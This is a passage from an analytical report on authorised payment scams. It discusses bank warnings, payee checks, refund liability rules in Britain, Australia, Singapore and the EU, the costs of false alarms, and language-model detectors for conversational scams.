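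Specific warnings also seem to work better than vague ones. Modic and Anderson, in *Reading This May Harm Your Computer* (2014), found that people were less likely to click through a malware warning when it described the harm concretely than when it made a general threat. A bank can apply this by replacing "Beware of fraud" with "The police will never ask you to move money to a safe account".

Warnings become less effective with repetition. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), tracked people's brain activity and eye movements over five days and found that they paid less and less attention to warnings they had seen before. In a three-week field experiment, people also became less likely to heed warnings about apps they were installing. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline a good deal.

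This matters most for slow scams. The average romance scam in UK Finance's figures involved 9.7 payments, so a victim could see the same message about ten times. Each payment that seems to go well gives her a reason to think the warning was wrong. A bank that shows warnings on every payment to a new account gives its honest customers the same reason to doubt them.

None of these experiments included a scammer on the phone telling people to ignore the message, or anyone who had spent months persuading them. The results are a reasonable guide to which of two warnings is better, but they probably exaggerate how well either would work on a real victim.

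A survey of victims wouldn't show how well warnings work, because it would leave out the people who stopped. Suppose 1,000 people are about to pay scammers, all of them see a warning, and 600 stop. A survey of the other 400 would find that they all saw the warning and paid anyway, even though it prevented 60 per cent of the payments. The usual statistics also leave out people who stop, because UK Finance counts a case only if someone lost money. A bank could measure the effect by randomly varying the warning and comparing how many customers in each group later report a scam.

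### Checking the payee's name

Britain's largest banks introduced a name check called Confirmation of Payee in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar one since October 2025. The customer types in the payee's name and account number. Her bank checks them with the receiving bank and tells her whether the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match. She can usually make the payment whatever the result.

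The check is well suited to what UK Finance calls malicious redirection, in which the victim means to pay someone genuine but the money goes to a criminal. If a house buyer receives an email with false bank details for her solicitor, the app will show her that the account belongs to someone else. This is new information to her, and she can confirm it with a phone call.

Checking the payee's name against the account does little against a malicious payee, because the victim is paying the person or company she intends to pay. A fake investment firm can open an account in its own name, and the app will report a match, which may reassure her. If the names don't match, the scammer can say the account belongs to the firm's "payment agent".

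The British figures fit this distinction. Losses to scammers posing as police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, and cases fell by 80 per cent. UK Finance thinks advertising campaigns and warnings during payment probably caused the fall. Over the same period, losses to investment scams rose from £171.7 million to a record £221.5 million. UK Finance says that people who believe in an investment tend to pay despite warnings, and that these scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual.

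The trends can't show how much the warnings or name checks achieved, because there is no similar group of customers without them to compare. Gangs may have moved to scams that the checks don't catch. Total losses to authorised scams barely fell, from £583.2 million in 2021 to £576.4 million in 2025.

### What goes when branches close

Bank branches now account for a small part of authorised scams in Britain. The table uses UK Finance's figures, and the last column shows 2025 losses divided by the number of payments.

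| How the victim paid | Lost in 2020 | Lost in 2025 | Average payment in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | £43.6m | £35.8m | £6,770 |
| Telephone banking | £17.8m | £20.3m | £5,570 |
| Internet banking | £262.5m | £218.5m | £2,180 |
| Mobile banking | £96.9m | £301.8m | £740 |

Branches handled 1 per cent of scam payments in 2025 and 6 per cent of the money lost. Even if tellers had stopped every one of those payments, victims would still have lost more than £540 million. Branch payments tend to be large, however, so questioning the customers who make them is worth the time.

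When a branch closes, its customers lose a private room and someone who may notice that they are shaking. They also lose a delay, because a frightened customer has to travel to a branch, often without the scammer, but can use an app at any hour while the scammer is still talking to them.

Banks can phone customers whose online payments look suspicious, and this could be fairly cheap if their software doesn't flag too many genuine payments. Victims made about 410,000 mobile payments to scammers in 2025. If the software had flagged all of them, along with four genuine payments for every scam, and each call had lasted 20 minutes, as Pitts's conversation did, the banks would have needed about 400 full-time staff across the industry. At £40,000 each, the staff would have cost £16 million, compared with the £301.8 million that victims lost through these payments. If only one flagged payment in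 50 were a scam, the banks would need about 4,000 staff at a cost of £160 million, and 49 of every 50 calls would hold up a customer making a genuine payment.

In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 83 per cent of British adults said they were happy with "slight delays" if these kept their payments secure. Respondents weren't asked about a 20-minute interview, and it is easy to favour caution when no payment is waiting.

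### Could an AI ask the teller's questions?

An AI system could hold this conversation inside the app, at any hour and without a queue. It could ask how the customer met the person she is paying, follow up on vague answers and compare what she says with her past payments. It would question the fiftieth customer of the day as carefully as the first. Its questions could also change each time, so customers should be slower to start ignoring them than they are with a fixed warning.

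No bank seems to have published a trial of such a system. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which an AI rebutted conspiracy claims that had just been planted in another conversation. That AI had information on which claims were false, but a bank's AI would first have to get a coached customer to reveal what the scammer had told her.

It would also lack several of Pitts's advantages. It couldn't hear that someone else is in the room, and the scammer may be watching the customer's screen and dictating her replies. Criminals could open accounts to practise against it, then prepare victims for the difficult questions. If customers get used to discussing their payments in a chat window from "the bank", scammers will also build fake ones.

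For now, it would be sensible to use the AI as a first step. It could question customers about flagged payments while the bank holds the money, and hand the case to a person if an answer is worrying. A smooth answer shouldn't automatically release a very large payment, for the same reason that it shouldn't satisfy a teller.

To find out whether this helps, a bank could randomly assign flagged payments to a written warning, an AI conversation or a call from staff. It would need to follow the customers for several months, because some scams take that long to discover. It should also count the genuine payments that customers abandoned out of irritation, because an AI could stop almost every scam by asking so many questions that people give up.

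## Who bears the loss, and how that changes behaviour

Payment holds, phone calls and trained tellers cost money, and how much a bank will spend on them depends partly on who bears the loss when a scam succeeds. The law can leave the loss with the customer and merely allow the bank to step in. It can also require the bank to step in, or make it pay for the scams it fails to stop.

### Permission, duty and liability

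Permission with a safe harbour, as American brokers have, protects a firm that holds a payment but gives it no incentive to do so. If a broker lets the 78-year-old widow wire $180,000 to her "friend", she bears the loss. The broker may stop the wire anyway, out of decency or to keep her as a client, but a fraud team that saves customers millions still appears in the firm's accounts only as a cost. A firm may even prefer not to investigate too closely, because a written record of its suspicions would be embarrassing if it then let the payment through.

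Under a duty to intervene, a regulator can fine a firm that skips the required steps, even if no customer has lost money. Firms then do what the regulator can check. If the law requires a warning on every payment to a new account, firms will show one even if few customers read it. A broad duty to take "reasonable steps" discourages such box-ticking but leaves firms unsure what is enough.

A firm that is liable for scam losses has a reason to find out which checks work, because a check saves it money only by stopping a scam. A 20-minute call costs about £8 in pay if the employee earns £40,000 a year. If such calls stop half the scams they interrupt, and the bank bears half of each refund, calling a real victim saves the bank £185 on average, based on the average mobile scam payment of £740. The calls then pay for themselves if at least one flagged payment in 23 is a scam. One in 46 would be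 enough for a bank that bore the whole loss, while a bank that bore none of it would have no direct financial reason to call.

This calculation leaves out the other 22 customers, who were making genuine payments, unless they complain or move their accounts. A firm that pays for scam losses but not for its customers' wasted time will tend to interrupt too often.

### Britain's refund rule

Before October 2024, refunds for authorised scams in Britain depended largely on a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed it refunded 68 per cent of the money their customers lost to these scams, while other firms, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, refunded 17 per cent. These figures come from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned to assess its own policies.

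Refunds became compulsory on 7 October 2024. If a man sends £30,000 to a fake investment firm with a British bank account, his bank must normally refund him within five business days, though it may deduct up to £100. The bank that received the money bears half the cost. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. It excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. It would still not cover Fiona Philipp's £700,000, which went to the United Arab Emirates.

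Making the receiving bank pay half was the biggest change. Scammers often move the money through "mules", people who let criminals pass funds through their accounts. A bank with many mules used to pay almost nothing towards the losses of victims who were tricked into authorising payments. Now it has a reason to find and close the mules' accounts.

The rule also sets a consumer standard of caution, which requires customers to pay attention to relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report if the bank needs one. The bank can refuse to refund a customer who does not meet this standard. A warning that fails to stop a payment is therefore still useful to the bank as evidence against the customer.

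Banks can't use this defence, or deduct the £100, if the customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves from the scam. The regulator's definition of vulnerability covers recent bereavement as well as dementia. The exemption protects people whom a warning is least likely to help. But the bank makes the first decision about who is vulnerable, and it gives up a possible defence each time it decides that a customer is. Frontier Economics found that the share of claims in which firms identified vulnerability ranged from 2 to 38 per cent. One firm refused more than a quarter of claims for lack of caution, while others refused none. Differences between their customers are unlikely to explain gaps that wide.

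Victims get more of their money back under the rule. Firms refunded 54 per cent of the value of authorised scams before it and 65 per cent after it. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher figure, 88 per cent or £316 million over the first 18 months, because it excludes claims that firms judged ineligible.

There is no sign so far that guaranteed refunds have made customers careless, as some people predicted they would. Firms have rejected only about 3 per cent of claims for lack of caution, but that doesn't prove much, because some firms told Frontier Economics that the standard was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. The prediction hasn't had a proper test either, because a refund can't make people careless if they don't know about it, and only 24 per cent of people in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed.

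### What happened to fraud

In the rule's first year, scammers took £73 million less, a fall of about 21 per cent, through Faster Payments, the system that carries most of these scam payments, than in 2023. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, though it rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly because of small scams involving goods and services.

Banks' total spending on refunds didn't change, because they were refunding a larger share of a smaller loss. They spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on other things, mostly detecting and preventing fraud. One firm that had never signed the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that the prospect of having to pay refunds led its chief executive to order a review. The firm then brought in new detection software, clearer payee checks and a system for holding risky payments. The regulator had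 begun publishing each bank's fraud record in 2023, but this doesn't seem to have had much effect on what firms did.

The largest improvements came at firms with the worst records. Scam money received, relative to total payments, fell by between 52 and 94 per cent at the five firms where it had been highest, and by at most 23 per cent at the five where it had been lowest. This is the expected pattern if the rule worked, because the worst firms had the most to lose from it. But some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. A firm that money mules happened to favour in 2023 is likely to have a lower rate a year later, and firms with weak controls may already have been improving them.

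Unlike the study of American state laws, the evaluation had no control group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Other changes made at about the same time may therefore account for some of the estimated £73 million benefit. Parliament's extra 72 hours for suspicious payments took effect on 30 October 2024, as Frontier Economics notes in its technical report, and more firms had to start checking payees' names that same month. Fraud might also have risen without the rule, as online payments grew and scammers used AI more, in which case the true benefit is larger than £73 million.

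Some of the missing fraud may also have moved elsewhere. After several stable years, losses on scam payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That increase has to be subtracted from the domestic fall. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period, but this growth doesn't offset the fall, because it began before the rule and most of it is already in the domestic total.

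The effect on the overall result is large:

| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in domestic scams | £73m |
| Firms' extra costs | £44m to £56m |
| Net benefit | £17m to £29m |
| Add: similar fall in scams that victims had not yet reported (assumed) | £18m |
| Subtract: rise in scam payments abroad, if the rule caused all of it | £39m |
| Net benefit after both adjustments | −£4m to £8m |

The rule is unlikely to have caused the whole international increase, so the last row is probably too pessimistic. That row also leaves out victims' distress and the time honest customers lost. Liability probably reduced domestic fraud, since the timing, the pattern across firms and the firms' own accounts all suggest it did. It is still uncertain whether liability has reduced fraud by more than it cost.

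### The scams that take longest to surface

UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, disputes the evaluation's positive findings. Its own figures show that authorised fraud rose by 19 per cent in 2025, and it argues that the evaluation undercounts romance and investment scams, in which victims may keep paying for months or years before they realise they are being defrauded.

UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the money moved. If a woman began paying a fake trading site in March 2024 and discovered the fraud in early 2025, UK Finance would add her loss to its 2025 total, although the refund rule didn't exist when she started paying. Counting scams by payment date is the better way to judge a rule that changed what banks do when a customer pays. When Frontier Economics sorted its data by claim date and left out investment scams,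 its figures broadly matched UK Finance's.

But UK Finance is right that the comparison misses losses reported late. To compare like with like, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, which had made up 80 per cent of the reported value in 2023. Victims of investment scams can take far longer to report them. Refundee, a company that represents victims, put the average delay as high as 18 months across 594 of its cases. So the 21 per cent fall applies mainly to scams that victims discover quickly. We can only guess whether losses from slower scams fell as much, because banks stand to lose more on them but the victims are also harder to persuade.

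AI could expand these scams the most, because they consist mainly of weeks of friendly chat. Their victims may also miss out on refunds, because a customer has to report a scam within 13 months. If Refundee's cases are at all typical, many investment victims won't know by then that they have anything to report.

UK Finance complains that banks are the only companies paying, although most scams begin online or through phone networks. Banks would gain if other companies shared the cost, but the Payment Systems Regulator, which would not gain, also wants technology and phone companies to do much more. A social network that shows a fake investment advertisement earns money from it and pays nothing towards the refund.

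### Rules that reach beyond banks

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework gives banks, phone companies and digital platforms a duty to intervene. They must prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. Several of these obligations require "reasonable steps", which industry codes will define in more detail, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin puts the maximum penalty at A$50 million per contravention, and victims will be able to sue for damages.

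Little of this applies yet. In May 2026 the government named the first companies covered, which had to join a free complaints scheme by 1 September (HSF Kramer, *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework*, 2026). Most of the duties start on 31 March 2027, and more are expected by the end of that year (ASIC, the regulator responsible for the banks, *Scams Prevention Framework*). The government has also consulted on automatic compensation for losses under A$3,000 (Baker McKenzie, *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released*, 2026). Automatic payment makes sense for small sums, because working out which of three companies failed could cost more than the victim lost.

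Singapore ties compensation to specific failures. Its Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*. Under the authorities' original proposal, described in Fintech News Singapore's *FIs and Telcos May Have to Bear Full Loss for Phishing Scams*, a bank that breached any of its set duties would bear the whole loss. If the bank complied but the phone company didn't, the phone company would pay. If both complied, the customer would receive no compensation.

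This gives companies a clear list of things to do but little reason to do more. It also covers only unauthorised transactions that result from phishing, according to the *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2023) from IMDA, the country's communications regulator. It therefore doesn't help victims who are tricked into authorising payments themselves.

Under the European Union's new Payment Services Regulation, a bank would have to refund a scammed customer in full if the scammer posed as that bank and the customer reported the scam to both the bank and the police. The bank could refuse if it had good reason to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence, but it would have to justify the refusal. Phone and internet companies would have to take measures against impersonation on their networks. Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt, in *The PSR and PSD3 move forward*, add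 that banks would be liable for failing to monitor transactions properly.

The regulation also contains a small circuit breaker. Customers could set their own spending limits, and a higher limit requested by app or phone would take effect only after a delay, four hours by default. They could switch the delay off, but that change would also be delayed (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). A scammer who talked someone into raising a limit would therefore have to keep control of them until the delay ended.

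According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, online platforms would have to repay banks that had refunded fraud victims if the platforms had been told about the fraudulent content and hadn't removed it. This gives banks a reason to report fake advertisements and platforms a reason to act on the reports, but it gives platforms little reason to search for scams themselves. The rule may also miss many scams on social media. Many of these involve fake investments, which the refund for bank impersonation doesn't cover, and a platform has nothing to repay if the bank never refunds the victim.

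None of this is law yet. National governments backed the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, which means late 2028 at the earliest. The European Commission is pursuing platforms separately. On 3 December it accused Meta, in a preliminary finding, of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements (PYMNTS, *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections*, 2026).

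The help-desk victim who wired $49,500 shows how much these rules differ:

| | Position in early December 2026 | Who may have to pay | Would the victim get a refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | In force since October 2024 | Sending and receiving banks, half each | Probably, if the money went to a British account |
| Australia | Most duties start in March 2027 | A bank, phone company or platform that failed in its duties | Only if one of them had failed |
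| Singapore | In force since December 2024 | The bank, then the phone company, if in breach | No, because the victim made the payment |
| European Union | Awaiting a final vote | The victim's bank, and sometimes a platform | Not under the impersonation rule, because the scammer posed as Microsoft |

### What liability might do to AI providers

The British rule covers only payment firms, and the other three arose from concerns about banks, phone networks and online platforms. A government that wanted AI companies to share the losses would first have to decide what to hold them responsible for. A company might have supplied the model a scammer used to write messages, or the assistant a victim consulted before paying.

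If an AI company had to bear half the loss whenever its assistant had discussed the payment with the victim, a single claim could exceed what it earns from a customer over a lifetime. The FBI puts the average loss for victims over 60 at $38,500, so one claim would cost the company $19,250, or about 80 years of a $20 monthly subscription. The company can't inspect the payee's account or hold the money, so its cheapest defence would be to refuse to discuss whole subjects, such as moving savings into cryptocurrency or how to answer a bank's questions about a transfer.

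Nearly all the people these refusals would turn away are not being defrauded. The refusals would also turn away victims who want a second opinion about someone teaching them to trade, and an isolated victim may have nobody else to ask. Banks are less able to protect themselves this way, because a bank that refused every large payment would soon lose its customers, while an AI company can refuse a few awkward topics and keep nearly all its revenue.

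Limiting liability to dangers the company knew about would create the opposite problem, because scanning conversations for signs of fraud would produce evidence against the company. It might then scan less and delete its records sooner. Strict rules for the large providers could also push gangs to run freely available models on their own computers, where no company sees the conversation, much as Britain's rule may have pushed some scams abroad.

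Attributing the loss is the harder problem. Bank records show who sent how much to whom, and in Britain the sending and receiving banks each owe half because they handled the money. Nobody has to prove that either bank could have stopped the scam. A conversation leaves no comparable record of harm. In a romance scam, the victim may have exchanged hundreds of messages with several workers and seen a fake trading site and a video call. If a chatbot translated a third of the messages, there is no obvious way to say what share of the loss it caused.

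Experiments can measure the average effect of AI on a group, but a court would want to know whether a particular victim would have paid without it. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, 67.5 per cent of people followed the AI's advice and 59.9 per cent followed a human's. If everyone who would follow a human would also follow the AI, only about 11 per cent of those who followed the AI did so because it was an AI. In Gressel and colleagues' week-long simulation, 46 per cent complied with the AI and 18 per cent with the human, so the same calculation gives 61 per cent, though from just 22 people. A court that asked whether the AI "more likely than not" made the difference would reach opposite answers from these two experiments. The company could also argue that the scammer would have used a competitor's model.

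Manipulation that never leads to a payment is harder still to compensate, because there is no agreed sum to refund. If a man stops speaking to his sister after months of conversation with a chatbot, a court would have to decide whether the chatbot caused the estrangement, whether the estrangement was a harm, and how much compensation to award for it.

A narrower rule could avoid most of these problems by borrowing the EU's approach to platforms. An AI company would pay a fixed penalty if the police or a bank told it that an account was running scams and it left the account open. Nobody would need to work out what each message contributed to each loss, and the company would have no reason to refuse ordinary questions about money. But victims rarely know which model wrote the messages they received, so few reports would arrive, and the company would also need a duty to look for such accounts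 itself.

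## False alarms, missed cases and the cost of delay

A bank or AI company that looks for scams will also interrupt people who aren't involved in one. Even an accurate detector can interrupt honest people far more often than it catches a scam, because almost all payments and conversations are honest. A check is therefore worth having only if it helps victims more than it harms the other people it delays.

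### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a bank processes 100,000 payments, 50 of which go to scammers. Its software flags 80 per cent of the scam payments and 1 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest payments | About 1,000 | About 98,950 | 99,950 |

Only about 4 per cent of the flags are right, so the bank interrupts 25 honest customers for every victim. This happens even though the software catches 80 per cent of victims and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of honest customers, because honest customers vastly outnumber victims. An employee who phoned 20 flagged customers a day would reach no victims on almost half of all days, and might well start to assume that every call was a waste of time.

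Real scams are rarer than this. Frontier Economics found about 90 scam payments per million Faster Payments in the year after Britain's refund rule took effect, down from 122 per million in 2023. At 90 per million, the same software would catch about seven scams in 100,000 payments and raise 139 false alarms for each scam caught. To reduce that to five false alarms per scam caught, it would have to wrongly flag no more than 36 honest payments in 100,000.

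British banks seem to flag far fewer than 1 per cent of payments. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's estimates of what new rules will cost, reviewed the figures behind the banks' 72-hour holding power in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). These include UK Finance's estimate that between 2.7 million and 16.4 million payments, or 0.04 to 0.24 per cent of the total, raise a potential fraud alert. If those alerts included 80 per cent of scam payments, and scams occurred at the 2023 rate, there would be between 3 and 24 false alarms for each scam. The example's figure of 25 is therefore near the top of a realistic range. The example assumes too many scams and too many wrong flags, but the two errors roughly cancel out.

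The range is a rough estimate. An earlier version of the government's assessment gave the number of alerts as 16 million to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error. The RPC also pointed out that the assumed split between scams and "false flags" was based partly on UK Finance's judgement.

### When a hold is worth the trouble

A hold pays for itself when

p × L × s > (1 − p) × c

where p is the chance that the flagged payment is a scam, L is the loss if it is, s is the chance that the hold prevents that loss, and c is the cost of delaying an honest payment. The left side is the average saving from a hold, and the right side is the average cost to honest customers.

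If the loss in the first example is £5,000 and a hold works half the time, interrupting a scam saves £2,500 on average. The bank also interrupts 25 honest customers for each scam, so holding the flagged payments is worthwhile if a delay costs an honest customer less than about £100. With 139 false alarms per scam, the break-even cost falls to £18.

The answer also depends on the type of scam. The table uses UK Finance's 2025 figures and the same assumptions of 25 false alarms per scam and a hold that works half the time.

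| Scam | Average payment | Break-even cost if the hold saves one payment | Average loss per case | Break-even cost if it saves the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (goods never arrive) | £450 | £9 | £670 | £13 |
| Romance | £640 | £13 | £6,190 | £124 |
| Investment | £3,870 | £77 | £14,870 | £297 |

Purchase scams made up 71 per cent of British cases, and on these numbers a long hold is hardly ever worthwhile for them. For romance scams, timing makes a tenfold difference. L should equal everything the victim would otherwise go on to lose, which is greatest at the first payment. But the first payment is often small and looks like any other transfer to a new friend.

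The formula leaves out distress, and including it would strengthen the case for holds. Frontier Economics used a survey in which 85 per cent of victims reported long-term effects, such as losing trust in other people, and a refund doesn't undo those.

The £100 test also hides how unevenly the costs fall on honest customers. Suppose a bank delays 1,000 honest payments. For 990 customers the delay is a £5 nuisance, but the other ten miss a deadline and lose £5,000 each. The average cost is about £55, so the hold passes the test, yet ten people each lose as much as a typical victim in the example. A bank can reduce this harm cheaply by giving customers with a real deadline, such as a house purchase, a fast way to have someone review the hold.

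### Starting with a question

A bank can respond to flags in steps. It can ask every flagged customer a question, briefly pause the payments that still look suspicious while an employee calls, and place long holds only on the few that remain suspicious. The next table applies these steps to the 1,040 flags in the first example. The costs and the number of customers cleared at each step are assumptions.

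| Step | Honest payments affected | Scams affected | Cost per honest payment | Total cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the app | 1,000 | 40 | £1 | £1,000 |
| Short pause and a call | 100 | 32 | £10 | £1,000 |
| Long hold | 20 | 30 | £100 | £2,000 |

A long hold on all 1,040 payments would cost honest customers £100,000 and save victims the same amount. The graduated version costs honest customers £4,000 and saves victims £75,000, with staff pay for the calls adding about £1,060 to the cost. It prevents 15 scams instead of 20, because the bank releases the payments of ten victims who give acceptable answers, but only 20 honest customers face a long hold instead of 1,000.

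By the last step, 60 per cent of the remaining payments are scams, so a long hold would now be worthwhile even if it cost an honest customer £3,750.

This works only if each step gives the bank new information. If coaching got 30 of the 40 victims past the first question, the bank could prevent at most five scams, even if it made no mistakes afterwards. For very large payments, going straight to the call would be safer.

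### Errors at real banks

Nobody outside the banks can replace these assumptions with good data. Frontier Economics asked British firms about the friction their checks cause, but the firms gave no comparable figures on false alarms, the share of payments they hold or the number of honest payments they delay. Their answers were mostly descriptive. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another said it had held more payments at first but was now resolving them faster and stopping fewer genuine ones.

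The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and banks, reported relatively few complaints about delays. This is only mildly reassuring, since someone whose payment arrives two days late has little reason to complain formally. Customers also kept using Faster Payments, which handled 12 per cent more payments in the first year of the refund rule.

One of the few measurements of lost legitimate business concerns "open banking" payments, in which a customer pays a shop directly from a bank account through another company's service. One such company told Frontier Economics that the share of payments completed fell by around 10 percentage points after a bank began requiring a card reader the first time a customer paid a merchant this way. It also gave examples of customers having to click through six to 16 screens. The company loses money when customers give up, so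 it had reason to choose striking examples.

Account freezes and closures can do much more damage than a delayed payment, because they can cut someone off from wages and rent money. Firms told Frontier Economics that they freeze or close accounts they suspect of receiving scam money. The evaluation rated the risk of people losing access to banking as limited, largely because several big firms said their existing controls were adequate. It gives no count of closures, and firms are not a reliable source on how often they freeze or close accounts by mistake.

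Australia has slightly better figures for missed cases. ASIC's *Scam prevention, detection and response by the four major banks* (2023) found that the country's largest banks detected and stopped about 13 per cent of the scam payments their customers made, not counting scams prevented at an earlier stage. ASIC's *Anti-scam practices of banks outside the four major banks* (2024) put the figure for smaller banks at 19 per cent by value in 2022–23. The first example, in which a bank stops 40 per cent of scams by holding every flagged payment, may therefore be too optimistic. Customers of the four major banks bore 96 per cent of the losses, which gave the banks little financial reason to do better.

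Banks catch far more theft by people who break into an account than theft through authorised scams. UK Finance says its members stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal through unauthorised online, mobile and telephone banking in 2025. Checking the customer's identity helps stop break-ins, but not authorised scams.

### Detecting a scam in a conversation

A conversation contains evidence of a scam that a payment doesn't, such as a stranger who talks about love and then about cryptocurrency. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare built a detector that uses language models to look for such patterns (*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, 2026). It starts after three messages and keeps a running summary of who the sender claims to be and what they want. It checks the conversation every five messages at first, then every two once it suspects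 a scam.

In a test on 278 conversations, the system caught 126 of 128 scams (98.4 per cent) and wrongly flagged four of 150 harmless chats (2.7 per cent). It also caught all 83 romance scams in a separate collection, on average by the ninth message, although half of those conversations had at least 469 messages. Unaided people did much worse when 100 participants judged 12 conversations, recognising 73.5 per cent of the scams and clearing only 49.5 per cent of the honest chats. No participant was 65 or older, so the comparison leaves out a group that loses a great deal to scams.

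The false-alarm rate was higher when honest chats resembled scams. Adnan and colleagues wrote 76 such conversations, including messages from real recruiters and relatives who needed money. The system flagged five (6.6 per cent). With so few examples, the true rate could be from about 3 to 14 per cent.

Other detectors' error rates vary widely. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), commercial language models had an average false-positive rate of 0.24, compared with 0.02 for a small Korean model trained for the task. The best model of its type in *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) missed only 4.5 per cent of scams in one dataset, but its overall score implies that about 15 per cent of its flags were wrong. *One Size Fits All?* (2025), on phone calls, cites earlier research in which language models missed many scams and sometimes invented facts.

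These systems look for scams, not manipulation in general. One of the two scams that Adnan and colleagues' system missed was a romance-baiting chat that read like ordinary friendship and stopped before anyone mentioned money. Manipulation that never involves money may read like friendship from start to finish.

### One case in 100,000 conversations

Almost half the conversations in Adnan and colleagues' main test were scams. Nobody knows how common manipulation is in ordinary chats. If it occurred in one conversation in 100,000, the detector from the first example, with its 80 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would raise about 1,250 false alarms for each case it caught. Adnan and colleagues' system would catch more scams but also flag more honest chats, raising about 2,700 false alarms for each case caught.

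If there are 1,250 false alarms for every true one, and a true alarm still has an even chance of preventing a £5,000 loss, an alarm is worthwhile only if it costs an honest user less than £2. A brief question might cost less than that, but a message to the user's sister wouldn't.

Human review would also be expensive. A service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100,000 flags. If each flag took five minutes to review, the company would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days to find 80 cases.

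Current tests are also too small to show whether a detector is good enough. To be reasonably confident that a detector raises no more than one false alarm in 10,000 honest conversations, a company would need to test it on about 30,000 of them without a single false alarm. A test on 150 conversations can't distinguish a detector that is wrong once in 1,000 conversations from one that is wrong once in 100,000.

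Checking only the conversations where scams are more common reduces false alarms much more than a slightly better detector would. Suppose the company checks only conversations in which someone plans to pay a person they have never met, and one in 50 of these involves a scam. In 1,000 such conversations, the detector would catch 16 of the 20 scams. Even if it wrongly flagged 6.6 per cent of the others, as Adnan and colleagues' system did with scam-like chats, it would raise only about four false alarms for each scam it caught. But it would miss every victim who never mentions the payment.

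### The privacy cost of reading everything

A bank checks payment details it already has, but to search conversations for manipulation, software has to read what everyone writes, including people it never flags. In the example above, 100,000 conversations contain one case, which the company has a 40 per cent chance of both detecting and preventing. The expected saving is £2,000, or 2p per conversation. If people would pay more than 2p on average to keep a conversation unread, the search isn't worthwhile, even before counting false alarms.

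Detection gets worse when the detector reads less of a conversation. When Adnan and colleagues gave a simpler detector only the last six messages of each romance scam, it found 48 per cent of the scams, because the revealing details were often hundreds of messages earlier.

Better engineering can reduce the intrusion. Adnan and colleagues used models that anyone can download, so an organisation can run the detector on its own computers without sending chats to an AI company. Their main model has 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and is far too large for a phone. A model about a ninth of the size caught nearly as many romance scams but needed an average of 15 messages to detect them, instead of nine. *One Size Fits All?* proposes removing personal details from phone transcripts before analysis, with settings that users can adjust. *AI-in-the-Loop* uses federated learning, which trains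 a shared model without collecting everyone's conversations in one place. Even with these measures, people may still write less freely when they know software is assessing their relationships.

### Who gets stopped by mistake

Some customers face more false alarms than others. Firms told Frontier Economics that they aim their checks at cryptocurrency purchases, payments abroad and customers who seem vulnerable. One said it focuses on older people with large balances and people who aren't confident with technology. This is sensible if those customers face more scams, but it also means that competent older people have to explain their payments more often than younger people do.

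Targeting can also reinforce itself. A bank that checks older customers more closely will find more scams among them, and software trained on those results may then flag older people even more often.

Checks on international payments will probably affect migrants more than most people, although Frontier Economics gives no figures for migrants. Suppose a bank wrongly flags 1 per cent of domestic payments and 5 per cent of payments abroad. A woman who sends money to her parents overseas every month would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with 11 per cent for someone who makes monthly domestic payments. A bank could reduce this by learning to recognise her regular payments. Reading her messages might not help, because the honest chats that Adnan and colleagues' system flagged included a relative's genuine request for money.

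People with irregular incomes or unusual investments have a similar problem, since their ordinary payments don't fit the pattern of salary and mortgage that the software treats as normal. A delay may harm small businesses more than large ones, according to the RPC's review, because a late payment can leave staff or suppliers unpaid. Small businesses can agree with their bank to opt out of the 72-hour holds, but they then lose the protection too.

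### How scammers adapt

Scammers also learn what triggers a check. After British banks tightened controls on large payments, some firms told Frontier Economics that scammers were getting victims to send several smaller ones. The average number of payments per scam claim reached two in July 2025, against a long-run average of 1.7. A single month is weak evidence, but splitting payments is an obvious way around a fixed limit. If a bank checks only payments above £5,000, a scammer can take £20,000 in five payments of £4,000.

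The bank can respond by adding up payments to the same account. It could also check some smaller payments at random. If each of the five payments had a 20 per cent chance of being checked, the scammer would have a 33 per cent chance of avoiding every check. Random checks would delay more honest customers, so the bank should limit them to new payees and begin each check with a question.

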